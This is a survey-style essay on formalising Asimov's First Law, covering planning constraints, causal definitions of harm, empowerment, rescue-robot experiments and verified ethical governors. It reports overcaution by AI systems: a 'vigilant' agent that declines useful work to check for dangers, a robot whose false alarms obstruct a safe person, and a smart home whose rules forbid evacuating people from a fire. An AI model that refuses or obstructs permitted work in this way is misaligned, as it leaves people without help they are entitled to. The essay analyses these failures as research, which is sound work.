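Weld and Etzioni don't work out constraints for the pothole robot, but it is a good test of their notation. With restore(clear(road)), the robot has to remove the steamroller when it finishes, but it may leave it in traffic until then. With dont-disturb(clear(road)), it can't start the job. A better constraint is dont-disturb(clear(road) ∨ closed(road)), which lets the robot do the job if it closes the road before bringing in the steamroller. With the corrected rule for disavowing, the robot also can't reopen the road until it has removed the steamroller. The notation is therefore good enough for this job if somebody thinks of traffic beforehand.

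### Preventing harm by other people

Everything so far concerns harm that the agent itself causes. To address the inaction clause of the First Law, Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents a human from harming herself. They see a primitive form of vigilance in the prompt to confirm that you want to delete all your files.

Weld and Etzioni suggest adding a name to each constraint. With "self", the constraint applies to the agent's own actions, as before. With "Sam", the agent would clean up after Sam and try to prevent him from breaking dont-disturb constraints. With "everyone", it would do the same for all other agents.

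They then raise objections to their own proposal. The agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do, so it might undo something that Sam did on purpose. It also can't easily tell when Sam has finished, and might put away his tools while he is still using them. They expect that users would find vigilance extremely annoying. And in a complex world that it knows only in part, a vigilant agent might turn down useful work because it spends all its time checking for dangers it could prevent.

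That last objection applies to the First Law itself. The inaction clause outranks every order, and there is nearly always somewhere else to look for danger, so an agent that took the clause literally might never carry out an order. Limiting how far it should look would require defining which harms the agent is responsible for preventing, and the 1994 constraints include no such definition.

### A person walks in

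The planner's guarantee depends on the standard assumptions of classical planning. The agent must have complete and correct information about the starting state and be the only cause of change. Its actions must be indivisible and have completely predictable effects. The description of each action must also list every fact that the action changes, so if a robot moves a tray, the description has to mention each cup on it. Together, these conditions make up the environment assumption φ and the model.

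A softbot that tidies a disk at night, with nobody logged in, comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions. But suppose a user is working on paper.tex. The softbot copies the file to tape at 14:00, the user adds a paragraph at 14:01, and the softbot deletes the file at 14:02. In the softbot's model, the tape still holds a copy of the file, so the plan is provably safe. The user loses the new paragraph because the softbot was not the sole cause of change.

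The other assumptions also fail for a robot in a room with a person. The robot lacks complete information because it can't observe the person's intentions and may not see where she is. The effect of handing her a cup is unpredictable because she may not take hold of it. The handover isn't indivisible either, because she can change her mind halfway through.

Under the formal definition of dont-disturb, the softbot's plan can also break the constraint because of something another person does. Suppose the user deletes one of her own drafts while the softbot is working. The draft existed at the start and now neither exists nor has a copy on tape, so the plan has broken the constraint even though the softbot did nothing to the draft. To satisfy the formula, the softbot would have to stop her from deleting it. Weld and Etzioni's informal explanation requires only that none of the agent's actions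 make the condition false, so under that version the softbot would not be at fault. The two versions agree as long as the agent is the sole cause of change. Once other people can act, the constraint needs a definition of what it means for the agent to have caused something.

Amodei and colleagues warned of this problem in their 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They concluded that if an agent is penalized for any difference between the present state and the initial one, "it will resist any other source of change", including the actions of other agents.

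Weld and Etzioni acknowledge most of these limits. They write that they want to illustrate the technical issues Asimov's law raises, and do not claim to have found the "right" way to formalise it. They leave open whether dont-disturb and restore are the right constraints, and how an agent could make trade-offs without the computationally demanding methods of decision theory. They also have no good way to limit the use of resources. For example, making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, but the agent may have to examine every plan to find the smallest number. In their view, the most important open question is how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information.

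### Constraints under uncertainty

Pynadath and Tambe, in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), responded to the call to arms with a method for agents that can't predict exactly what will happen. (Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) deals with agents that keep learning.) Pynadath and Tambe's method uses Markov decision processes, which divide the world into states and give the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function scores the states and actions. Planning produces a policy, which names an action for every state.

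*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch for a research group at the University of Southern California. For each meeting, an assistant had to decide whether to delay it, wait, or ask its user. Its model had 2,800 states and included the probability that the user would move from one place to another, so the assistant was no longer the only cause of change. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the delays without human intervention.

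Some users wanted guarantees that didn't depend on the reward function, so the researchers let them add four types of constraint:

| Constraint | What it demands of the policy |
|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The probability of ever reaching the state is 0 |
| Forbidden action | The probability of ever taking the action in that state is 0 |
| Required state | The probability of eventually reaching the state is 1 |
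| Required action | The probability of eventually taking the action in that state is 1 |

Some users, for example, forbade their assistants to move meetings to lunchtime. If a meeting is set for 11:45, the algorithm then rules out a 15-minute delay, however high its expected reward. If constraints rule out every action in some state, the algorithm also forbids that state and any action that might lead to it.

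The algorithm ranks policies first by whether they avoid everything forbidden, then by how many requirements they satisfy, and last by expected reward. Each step takes longer than in the standard algorithm by a factor that grows only linearly with the number of constraints. Scerri and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has zero probability of violating a forbidding constraint if and only if the algorithm marks the starting state as safe. The agent can detect conflicting constraints and notify the user.

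The algorithm determines what is forbidden using only which outcomes have a probability above zero, regardless of how large that probability is. The guarantee therefore holds even if the designers get the probabilities badly wrong, as long as they don't give a possible outcome a probability of zero.

For the same reason, the method works better for constraints about meetings than for constraints about injuries. Almost everything a robot does near people carries some small risk of hurting someone, so in an accurate model, a constraint that requires the probability of harm to be exactly zero would forbid nearly every state. The algorithm doesn't record how likely a violation is, so if no policy is completely safe, it moves on to the requirements and the reward. It could then choose a policy that is certain to hurt someone over one with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, if the first has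 the higher reward.

### Leaving other people able to act

A user of dont-disturb has to think of everything worth protecting, because the agent may change anything that isn't on the list. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, reverse this default and let the agent change only the features that its user has explicitly permitted. In their slides, a human tells a robot to turn off a switch in a room with a carpet, boxes and doors. The robot begins with the best policy that has no side effects and may then ask whether certain side effects are acceptable. It chooses the question that minimises its maximum regret, which is how far its result could fall, in the worst case, below what a better question would have allowed.

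Sometimes every policy has side effects. In a 2020 follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a room where every route to the switch disturbs something. The robot might ask whether it may move a particular box. The aim is to ask as few questions as possible before finding a safe policy or proving that none exists. This protects things the user forgot to mention, but only if the model includes them. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) regard incomplete models as inevitable in practice.

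In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) return to classical planning and ask which side effects matter. A simple approach is to count every fact a plan changes that the goal didn't require it to change, and choose the plan with the fewest such changes. They compare this with choosing plans that leave other agents able to reach their own goals.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches. Animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary planner found a route that changed 17 facts unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan with the fewest unnecessary changes made 13 but still blocked all three goals. When the planner instead minimised the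 number of blocked goals, it blocked only one.

So an agent can disturb less of the world and still hinder others just as much. Restore has the same problem, because a list of facts to put back doesn't show which of them other people depend on. Klassen and colleagues also distinguish blocking a goal from blocking one way of reaching it. In one of their plans, the raccoon can still get to the fountain but has to find a new route.

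Considering other agents takes more computation. In the truck example, ordinary planning took 0.5 seconds and minimising blocked goals took 38 seconds. In a storage problem, adding two irrelevant duplicates of every object raised the time needed to prepare the problem for the planner from 0.9 seconds to about 50. They attribute this to a naive implementation, but real rooms contain many irrelevant objects.

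The method also needs a list of the goals that others might have. An agent that preserves only its own abilities doesn't need one. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes a learning agent that earns extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later. This gives the agent no incentive to interfere with changes it didn't cause, although extending that result to random environments remained future work. But Klassen and colleagues point out that a tall robot can put an object on a high shelf that it can still reach but shorter agents can't.

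Weld and Etzioni's planner still leaves open the question they considered most important. It assumes that the robot finishes its plan before anyone else acts. It can make the robot leave a kitchen usable for the next cook, but it can't account for a cook who comes in while the robot is still carrying a pan of hot oil.

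## Defining harm and harm through inaction

Suppose the cook does come in, bumps into the robot and scalds her arm. To prove anything about harm, a verifier needs a formula that determines whether the robot harmed someone, both in this accident and in every other accident in the model.

The simplest candidate for ψ is "no human is ever injured". No robot can guarantee this, because a cook can get scalded while the robot is in another room. A proof would need an environment assumption φ that excludes every accident the robot can't prevent. A narrower candidate, "the robot never causes an injury", holds the robot responsible only for its own effects. But nobody can tell whether the robot caused an injury, or "allowed" one in the sense of the First Law, by looking at only one run of the system.

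### Comparing runs

Suppose a cleaning robot sees a visitor hurrying towards a wet staircase and stays silent. She slips and breaks her wrist. The silence made a difference only if she would have stopped when warned. A recording of the accident can be identical whether or not she would have stopped, because the robot never warned her.

Safety and liveness properties are both sets of permitted runs. No such set can express "the robot never causes an injury", because it would have to both include and exclude the same run. Whether the robot caused an injury depends on what would have happened otherwise, so the requirement applies to all the runs that a system could produce, taken together. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties in 2008. They are common in computer security. For example, showing that a program doesn't leak a password requires comparing runs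 that differ only in the password.

A model checker can check some hyperproperties by running two copies of the model side by side. Both copies start in the same circumstances, and only the robot's action differs. The hospital corridor model has 840 states, so the pair has up to 705,600.

"The same circumstances" is harder to define when people are involved. The corridor model lets the person make any permitted move, so the proof covers everyone, but we can't use the model to work out what she would have done if the cart had acted differently. A proof about causing harm therefore needs a more specific model of people than a proof about collisions.

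Causal models provide this specificity by describing a situation with variables and giving each one an equation that fixes its value, except for background variables, which are set outside the model. For the staircase, a background variable could record whether the visitor heeds warnings, and an equation could state that she falls unless the robot warns her and she heeds the warning. To find out what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, one keeps the background variables the same, changes the robot's action and recalculates the rest.

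Three cases will serve to compare the definitions that researchers have built on such models:

- **The rib:** a robot resuscitates a man whose heart has stopped, and breaks one of his ribs.
- **The warning:** the cleaning robot stays silent and the visitor breaks her wrist.
- **The exit:** the hospital cart is standing in a doorway with a flat battery when a fire starts, and a woman behind it dies.

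Both definitions below also need a utility for each outcome. We can arbitrarily set it to 1 for a person who is unhurt, 0.8 for one with a broken bone and 0 for one who dies.

### Harm measured from a default outcome

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add a default utility d, which is roughly how well off the person could expect to be. Suppose the robot took action x and the outcome was o. The action harmed the person if there is an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that

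H1: u(o) < d

H2: doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′)

H1 separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A customer who withholds a tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters can expect tips, but only fails to benefit him in a country where nobody expects them.

The word "caused" in H2 also needs a definition. The usual test, whether the outcome would have happened anyway, gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp whose inhabitants rebels were about to kill. The refugees would have died anyway, yet the drone plainly harmed them. Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's definition of causation, which allows the comparison to keep other facts as they actually were. If we keep the fact that the rebels did not attack, the refugees would have lived without the bomb, so the bomb caused their deaths.

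Holding facts fixed has a side effect, which Beckers and colleagues illustrate with a self-driving car. The car will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds, and its driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to take over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him (utility 0.5). Hitting the vehicle would have been worse (utility 0). If the comparison holds fixed that the car never hit the vehicle, then Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore define strict harm with a further condition:

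H3: u(o) ≤ u(o″)

where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have produced, with nothing held fixed. Doing nothing would really have produced the worse crash, so the car harmed Bob but didn't strictly harm him. Bob may object that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the vehicle. If the model includes that third action, the swerve strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle their dispute, but it shows that they disagree about which actions were possible.

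The rib case closely resembles another of their examples, in which a rescuer pulls a drowning woman from a river and fractures her arm. If the model offers only resuscitation or nothing, no better outcome was available and the robot did no harm. If it also includes compressions that would have saved the man without breaking a rib, the robot harmed him if d is 1. It did not harm him if d is 0, which reflects the view that a man whose heart has stopped can expect nothing better than death. The result also depends on the model's level of detail. If a separate variable records whether the heart restarted, one can keep the heart beating while removing the compressions, which leaves a living man with intact ribs. The robot then harmed him, though not strictly, even if it had only two options.

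In the warning case, silence harmed the visitor if she would have stopped when warned and d is above 0.8. In the exit case, the cart had no alternative once the fire started, so standing in the doorway cannot satisfy H2. The analysis should instead examine the cart's earlier decision to enter the doorway with a nearly empty battery.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that d applies to the outcome regardless of who caused it. The staircase shows the same problem as their example of a thief and golf clubs. If d is 1, a passer-by with no duty to warn anyone has also harmed the visitor by staying silent. If d is lowered to 0.8, the passer-by no longer counts as harming the visitor, but neither does someone who pushes her and breaks her wrist.

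They also describe an officer who doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, and a second one would have killed him if the officer had tried. The definition lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter didn't fire, which implies that the officer harmed a man he couldn't have saved. This is a serious fault for the First Law, because a robot can hardly "allow" something it couldn't prevent.

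Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the models to be small enough for a computer to try every possibility. That seems reasonable for a court examining one crash, but less so for a robot that must assess every action it might take on a busy ward. Weld and Etzioni's test for a broken constraint needed only a few comparisons per action because it did not involve working out who caused what.

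### Harm measured from a default action

Richens and colleagues compare what the robot did with a default action, written ā. If the robot took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each term multiplies the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, by how much better off the person would have been. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit b. Averaging over the possible outcomes gives the harm and benefit to expect before acting, and their first theorem connects these to ordinary expected utility (with the context left out for brevity):

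E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a] − E[h | a]

They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, compared with 50% without treatment. Treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1, because half of those it kills would have recovered on their own. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both, so a machine that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either, whereas doctors prefer treatment 1.

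Another of their theorems extends this to nearly any objective that scores only the context, the action and the outcome. Unless the choice of action alone settles what the person prefers, the environment can change so that the agent's best policy is needlessly harmful, meaning that another action offers at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Retraining the agent in the new environment doesn't help because, as on the staircase, records of outcomes don't show what would have happened otherwise. Richens and colleagues instead subtract λh from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. In a model of an antipsychotic drug, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the harm by 90% and the benefit of treatment by only 2%.

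The result depends heavily on the default action:

| Case | Harm if the default is to do nothing | Harm if the default is what a careful robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| The rib | 0, because he would have died | 0.2, if careful compressions would have spared the rib |
| The warning | 0, because silence is the default | 0.14, if there is a 70% chance that she would have stopped |
| The exit | 0, because the cart is doing nothing | 1, if it would have stopped beside the wall and she would have escaped |

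An advantage of this definition is that different agents can have different defaults. A passer-by who doesn't treat a patient fails to benefit him, while a doctor whose guidelines require treatment harms him. Beckers and colleagues reply with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and severe reaction in the patient. If the guidelines are the default, the doctor did no harm, which seems wrong. Richens and colleagues would use "no treatment" as the default here, because the question is about the effect of the drug. They offer no general method for choosing a default.

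A default may not be enough to define harm either. Richens and colleagues compare a thief who steals one dollar, and so stops a better thief from taking two, with someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Many people would say the thief harmed her victim but the shooter didn't harm the captive. Both stories have the same causal model, so no formula that uses only the model and the default can produce both verdicts. Richens and colleagues let the analyst also choose which causal paths to count.

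For a robot's duties, a default action is probably the better choice, because duties belong to particular agents. But "do no harm" then means "leave nobody worse off than the default would have", and somebody has to write the default for every task. Hospital protocols could serve as defaults, but a household robot has no equivalent for most of what it does. If its default is to stand still, the cart in the doorway again meets this definition of doing no harm.

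### Preserving options instead

Salge and Polani think that robots can't relate a word like "harm" to what their own sensors and motors do, and that people can't agree on its meaning anyway. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, propose giving the robot a quantity to preserve. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions could affect what it later perceives:

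empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent's sensors register afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that S carries about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If actions have predictable results, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. A person who can reach eight distinguishable places within the next few steps has 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot blocks her from four of them, her empowerment falls to 2 bits.

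A robot that protects people would try to maintain their empowerment as well as its own. *Asimov's Laws Won't Stop Robots from Harming Humans*, a Scientific American essay from the same research group, explains that opening a locked door for someone increases her empowerment, restraining her reduces it for a while, and seriously injuring her may remove it altogether. The robot would normally avoid pushing people but could push someone out of the way of a falling object.

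This approach handles the exit best. The cart reduces the empowerment of the people behind it as soon as it stops in the doorway, even before there is a fire, and the calculation needs no default for comparison. It must cover a long enough period, though, because a blocked door makes no difference to a person who couldn't reach it in the time considered. The approach also handles resuscitation well, because a dead man has no options, but empowerment doesn't measure the pain of a broken rib unless it limits what he can do.

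The warning is more difficult because empowerment depends on what a person could do, not on what she is about to do. The visitor can step aside whether or not anyone warns her, so her empowerment drops only when she falls. To identify a reason to warn her, the robot would have to predict her next steps and calculate what her empowerment would be at the bottom of the stairs.

Empowerment is useful for verification because a fixed model gives it one value in each state. A model checker could therefore test whether anyone's empowerment ever drops below some number of bits, without comparing runs. But more options don't always make people safer, as when a robot opens the balcony door for a toddler. Salge and Polani do not claim that empowerment is a complete account of ethical behaviour.

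### How far to look for danger

Doing nothing is one of the actions in a causal model, and it can count as harm like any other action unless the default exempts it. Suppose another robot on the floor above could have come down, noticed the puddle and warned the visitor. By the same reasoning as for the cleaning robot, it allowed her to come to harm, and so did every other robot in the building that had time to get there.

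Weld and Etzioni feared that an agent with a duty to prevent harm would neglect its work, and simple arithmetic supports their concern. If the hospital cart needs 4 minutes for a delivery, it can make 15 an hour. If it must also check 20 rooms on each trip, at 30 seconds a room, it can make only about four. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) formalises the First Law with an agent that has no other work to neglect, because its sole preference is to prevent others from coming to harm.

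Designers can limit the duty by place, time or role. For example, the rule "If the sensors detect a wet floor and a person within five metres is approaching it, call out within two seconds" is an ordinary safety property that needs no default and no theory of causes. But it covers only wet floors, so designers must write a separate duty for every hazard they can think of.

The inaction clause also affects the robot's design. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues point out that a component that only vetoes proposed actions can't satisfy the clause, because the rest of the robot might never propose a needed action, such as a warning. The component must be able to propose actions itself.

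### Robots that had to rescue someone

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a robot that generated and tested possible actions. They used small wheeled robots in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A could sense the hole, but robot H, which stood in for a human, could not and drove straight towards it.

Every half second, a simulator predicted the next ten seconds for about 30 actions that A might take. The researchers explain the method with four actions and a danger scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

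| Action of robot A | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous to the human, which here is to move ahead right and risk a collision. A compares several runs, including one in which it stands still. As printed, though, the rule ignores A's own safety once any of the actions puts the human at risk. It then allows A either to stand still or to drive into the hole if both are equally good for the human.

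On its own, A avoided the hole every time. With one H-robot present, A rescued H in every run by driving into its path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned it away from the hole. A person in a hurry might instead walk around A. The researchers then added a second H-robot at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved both H-robots in three, only one in 16 and neither in 14, so it saved at least one about 58% of the time.

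In the failed run they describe in detail, A's simulation gave it no reason to prefer either robot, so it tried to rescue both at once until it was too late for either. A succeeded when noise, in the form of small differences in position or timing, made one robot seem to be in danger first. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls one of the failures "really great dithering" and denies that the robot is ethical in any formal sense. If A had kept to its first choice, it would presumably have saved one robot more often, but the First Law doesn't require this and has no rule for choosing between two robots that are both about to come to harm.

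The experiment also depended on a laptop to run the simulator, an external tracking system to supply everyone's position, and a map fixed in advance.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) repeated the rescue with two humanoid Nao robots in a 3 by 2.5 m arena, and added spoken orders to cover the Second Law. The robot inferred where the "human" was going from the direction it faced. The researchers ran four experiments to show that the robot followed all three Laws.

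Alvarez, Berge and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics*, moved the task to a simulated grid of 15 by 15 squares, some covered in lava. Their robot had to guess whether a human was in danger from her direction of travel and her distance from the lava. In one variation, the human's route passed close to the lava but never crossed it, and the robot still tried to stop her. This false alarm got in the way of someone who was safe, but Alvarez and colleagues note that it didn't violate the First Law.

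When two humans are in equal danger, this robot saves whichever one its program considers last, an arbitrary rule that avoids the dithering. Alvarez and colleagues also had to define the Law's terms for their grid. "To injure" means moving into a human's square, and "inaction" means not attempting to stop a human who is heading for danger. By that definition, a robot that dithers until both humans die has obeyed the Law, because it was attempting to stop them.

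### The Three Laws with numbers

In the preprint *Vindicating the Three Laws of Robotics* (2025), which has not been through peer review, Tait argues that vague wording is what makes Asimov's Laws fail and rewrites them with measurable quantities. For each action a and each identifiable human h, the expected damage is

d(a, h) = E[∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) r(t) dt]

where r is the rate at which the action damages the person, physically or psychologically, T is how far ahead the robot must look, and λ (here a discount rate) makes later damage count for less. The robot must keep this figure below a threshold X for every person who hasn't given informed consent. It may not offset damage to one person against benefits to others. If no action keeps everyone below X, the robot chooses the action whose worst-affected person suffers least, and breaks ties by total damage. Adding up harms in this way is itself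 open to dispute. Beckers and colleagues doubt that a sum of individual harms, weighted by probability, is always appropriate, and develop alternatives in *Quantifying Harm* (2022).

With these definitions, an auditor who has a model and values for X, T and λ can calculate whether an action was permitted. The horizon T limits how far ahead the robot must look for danger. The threshold allows small risks, so the robot can still act, whereas an agent that must keep the probability of harm at exactly zero would be unable to. The fallback rule also gives a sensible answer in the rib case. The unconscious man can't consent, and if a broken rib exceeds X then so does death, so the robot resuscitates him.

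The numerical definition also creates loopholes. Suppose the threshold X is 1 and the discount rate λ is 0.1 per hour. An action that immediately causes an injury of 2.5 is forbidden, but an action that causes the same injury ten hours later is permitted because the injury is discounted to 0.92. Harm after time T doesn't count at all. The threshold applies to each action separately, so a robot could seriously harm someone through a long series of actions that each stay below it.

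The counterfactual problem also remains. Tait defines r as the damage "induced by" an action. If that means all the damage a person will suffer when the robot takes the action, a dying patient's damage may exceed the threshold X whatever the robot does. No action would then keep everyone below X, so the fallback rule would apply for as long as he is dying, and any order that doesn't minimise damage would conflict with the First Law. If "induced" means "caused", the formula needs a default to compare the action with.

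Tait describes the formal version as "iron-clad", but its footnotes leave the threshold, the time horizon and the exact order of priorities to the legal authorities in each country. He considers this an advantage because the Laws can then follow local custom. The preprint reports no implementation and gives no method for measuring r, so someone still has to decide how to compare different kinds of harm, such as lost sleep and a broken rib.

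## Ranking the laws and verifying the component that applies them

Researchers can check how a robot uses an estimate of harm even if they can't define harm. Computer scientists in Liverpool and roboticists in Bristol did this by letting a simulator predict who would get hurt and proving properties of the component that chooses between its predictions.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the rescue experiment with the hole as a program that a model checker could search. A real arena has infinitely many positions, so they used a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. They originally wanted to prove that the humans never fall in, but they couldn't, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person it had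 to reach. They proved instead that a human doesn't fall in if the robot believes that she is in danger and that it has a safe path to her.

The grid was also a poor model of the arena. Bremner and colleagues, who include all three of these researchers, report that a probabilistic version of the grid gave very different results from the real robots. They left the arena out of their own proof.

### A governor for the three laws

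Their robot has an ordinary controller and a separate ethical layer, which checks the controller's proposed tasks before the robot acts on them. In the tests, one small humanoid robot carried the ethical layer and another played the human. The arena contained two objects, one of them designated dangerous, and a task was simply a place to walk to. About once a second, the layer went through four steps:

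1. The controller proposes walking to one object or the other.
2. A simulator predicts where each task would leave the robot and the human.
3. If every task leaves the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, each a point where the robot could intercept her. The simulator tests these too.
4. A governor, which is a component that ranks or vetoes proposed actions by explicit rules, selects the best task.

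The governor compares tasks two at a time. It first prefers the task that keeps the human further from danger. If the tasks tie, it prefers the one that brings the robot closer to where the human ordered it to go, and if they tie again, the one that keeps the robot further from danger. The last two tie-breaks do not come from Asimov's laws. If the human is close to danger, the governor prefers a shorter walk, because a walking robot may fall over. Otherwise it prefers a longer wait at the interception point, which leaves room for errors in timing.

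In most of the tests, two tasks counted as equal under the First Law if both kept the human at least 1.5 m from the dangerous object. Without such a threshold, one extra centimetre of distance would take priority over any order. The designers chose this threshold, which largely determines what counts as harm.

### Better, worse or equal

To verify the governor, Bremner and colleagues separated it from the robot and replaced the simulator with a program that supplies every possible set of comparisons between two tasks. Under each law, the first task may be better than the second, worse or equal. The model checker ran the governor on every set, whether or not a real situation could produce it.

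Comparing two tasks has three possible results under each of the three laws and two under the tie-break, which allows no ties. The human is also either close to danger or not, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations. The reported model has 1,192 states, or about 11 per combination. This is plausible because the governor passes through several states while it reads the comparisons and applies its rules. Each property took less than a minute to check.

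Three tasks form three pairs, so the number of combinations rises to 54 × 54 × 54 × 2 = 314,928. The researchers stopped that search after a week. They then excluded inconsistent comparisons, such as ranking task 1 above task 2, task 2 above task 3, and task 3 above task 1. Of the 27 ways to compare three tasks under one law, 19 are consistent, as are 6 of the 8 ways to order them by the tie-break. This leaves at most 19 × 19 × 19 × 6 × 2 = 82,308 combinations. The reduced model had 1,708,076 states, and each property took about three days to check.

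For the Third Law, Bremner and colleagues proved that if an alternative to the task the governor selects would have been safer for the robot, it would have been worse for the human or for obeying her order. They proved similar properties for the other two laws.

A governor that never selects anything satisfies all three properties, so they also checked that it eventually selects a task. The check failed quickly when they allowed inconsistent comparisons, because a cycle of preferences has no best task, but it passed once they excluded such comparisons. Measured distances can't form a cycle. An exact tie on every comparison would also leave the robot without a task, and the proof assumes that this doesn't happen.

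The ranking property also has a short proof on paper. The selected task beats each alternative at the first comparison on which they differ. So if an alternative is safer for the robot, the selected task must be better under the First or Second Law. This proof holds for any number of tasks. The model checker adds evidence that the program works this way, although it checked an automatic translation of the governor's Python code, not the code itself.

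The pen-and-paper argument is useful because the robot sometimes had to compare five tasks. Bremner and colleagues consider the search with three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three, but the planner adds them to two that the controller has already proposed. Five tasks allow about 18 trillion combinations, even when inconsistent comparisons are excluded.

The proof takes the simulator's comparison of which task is "better for the human" as an input. If the simulator got this comparison backwards, the governor would send people towards danger and the theorem would still be true. The formal definition in the accepted manuscript has this error. It ranks the task that leaves the human closer to danger as better, contradicting the surrounding text. This is presumably a misprint, since the robots behaved correctly in the tests.

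The simulator also assumed that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which object is dangerous and stops within half a metre of the robot. Its timing was inaccurate enough that the robot sometimes reached the "human" from the side instead of waiting in her path. The governor can only choose among the tasks the planner suggests. If nobody programmed the planner to suggest shouting a warning, the robot will never shout one, and the proof won't reveal the omission.

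The ranking also changes what the First Law means. "A robot may not injure a human being" is a prohibition, but the governor only makes sure that no available task is predicted to be safer for the human than the one chosen. If every task would injure her, the robot still carries out one of them. The proof also does not show that anyone would want this ranking. Dennis and Fisher stress that they did not check whether it matched the values of the people affected.

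### Why the smart home forbade the evacuation

One response is that developers could ask those people for their values, write them down as explicit rules, and have the people sign off on the result, which would make the system "correct by construction". Dennis and Fisher reject this argument, citing the smart home that refused to evacuate people from a fire at night.

The house followed a formal version of the principle of double effect. An action is permissible only if it meets five conditions:

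1. The action itself is not bad.
2. None of its intended consequences is bad.
3. At least one intended consequence is good.
4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The consequences add up to more than zero.

The house could turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. As before, having the lights on scores −1 and people being safe scores +10.

| Option at night | Result | Total utility | Conditions it fails include |
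|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | People stay in danger | 0 | 5 |
| Lights only | People stay in danger | −1 | 5 |
| Evacuation only | Nobody can see to leave | 0 | 5 |
| Both | People leave and are safe | +9 | 4 |

To find out whether the lights are a means to safety, the program removes them and leaves everything else the same. People then can't see, so they can't leave and aren't safe, and condition 4 rules out the last option. Any negative utility, even −0.001, would have had the same effect. As the conditions are written, even doing nothing is impermissible.

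The program applied the principle correctly, so proving it correct would not have revealed the problem. Dennis and Fisher now favour a repair that makes the cost a separate side effect. Condition 4 then no longer forbids the evacuation, because people could still leave if the program removed that side effect.

The simplified model that Dennis and Fisher published seems to need another repair. It lists "people leave the house" and "lights on" as the intended consequences but assigns the +10 utility to "people are safe". If consequences without a listed utility count as zero, no intended consequence is good, so condition 3 forbids the evacuation even in daylight. The version they ran may have been different.

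People who sign off on rules approve statements such as "electricity costs something", and they may not foresee what the statements imply together. They can much more easily judge a decision in a particular situation. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking both whether the program applies its rules correctly and whether the rules produce the right decision in specific scenarios. They suggest that a system that learns its users' values could rerun a standard set of scenarios as its rules change, and flag any preferences that appear to conflict with standard ethics.

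### Ranked principles for an aircraft

An uncrewed aircraft's emergency landing provides a simple example of the second kind of check. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built an agent, called Ethan, that chooses between plans using an ordered list of ethical principles. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that Ethan is meant for exceptional circumstances, and that its designers assume testing or verification has already dealt with normal flight. In an emergency, a planner may produce plans that nobody has examined, each labelled with the principles it would violate.

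For the landing, the policy treats harming people as the most serious violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. It favours plans with fewer and less serious violations. The aircraft has up to four places to land:

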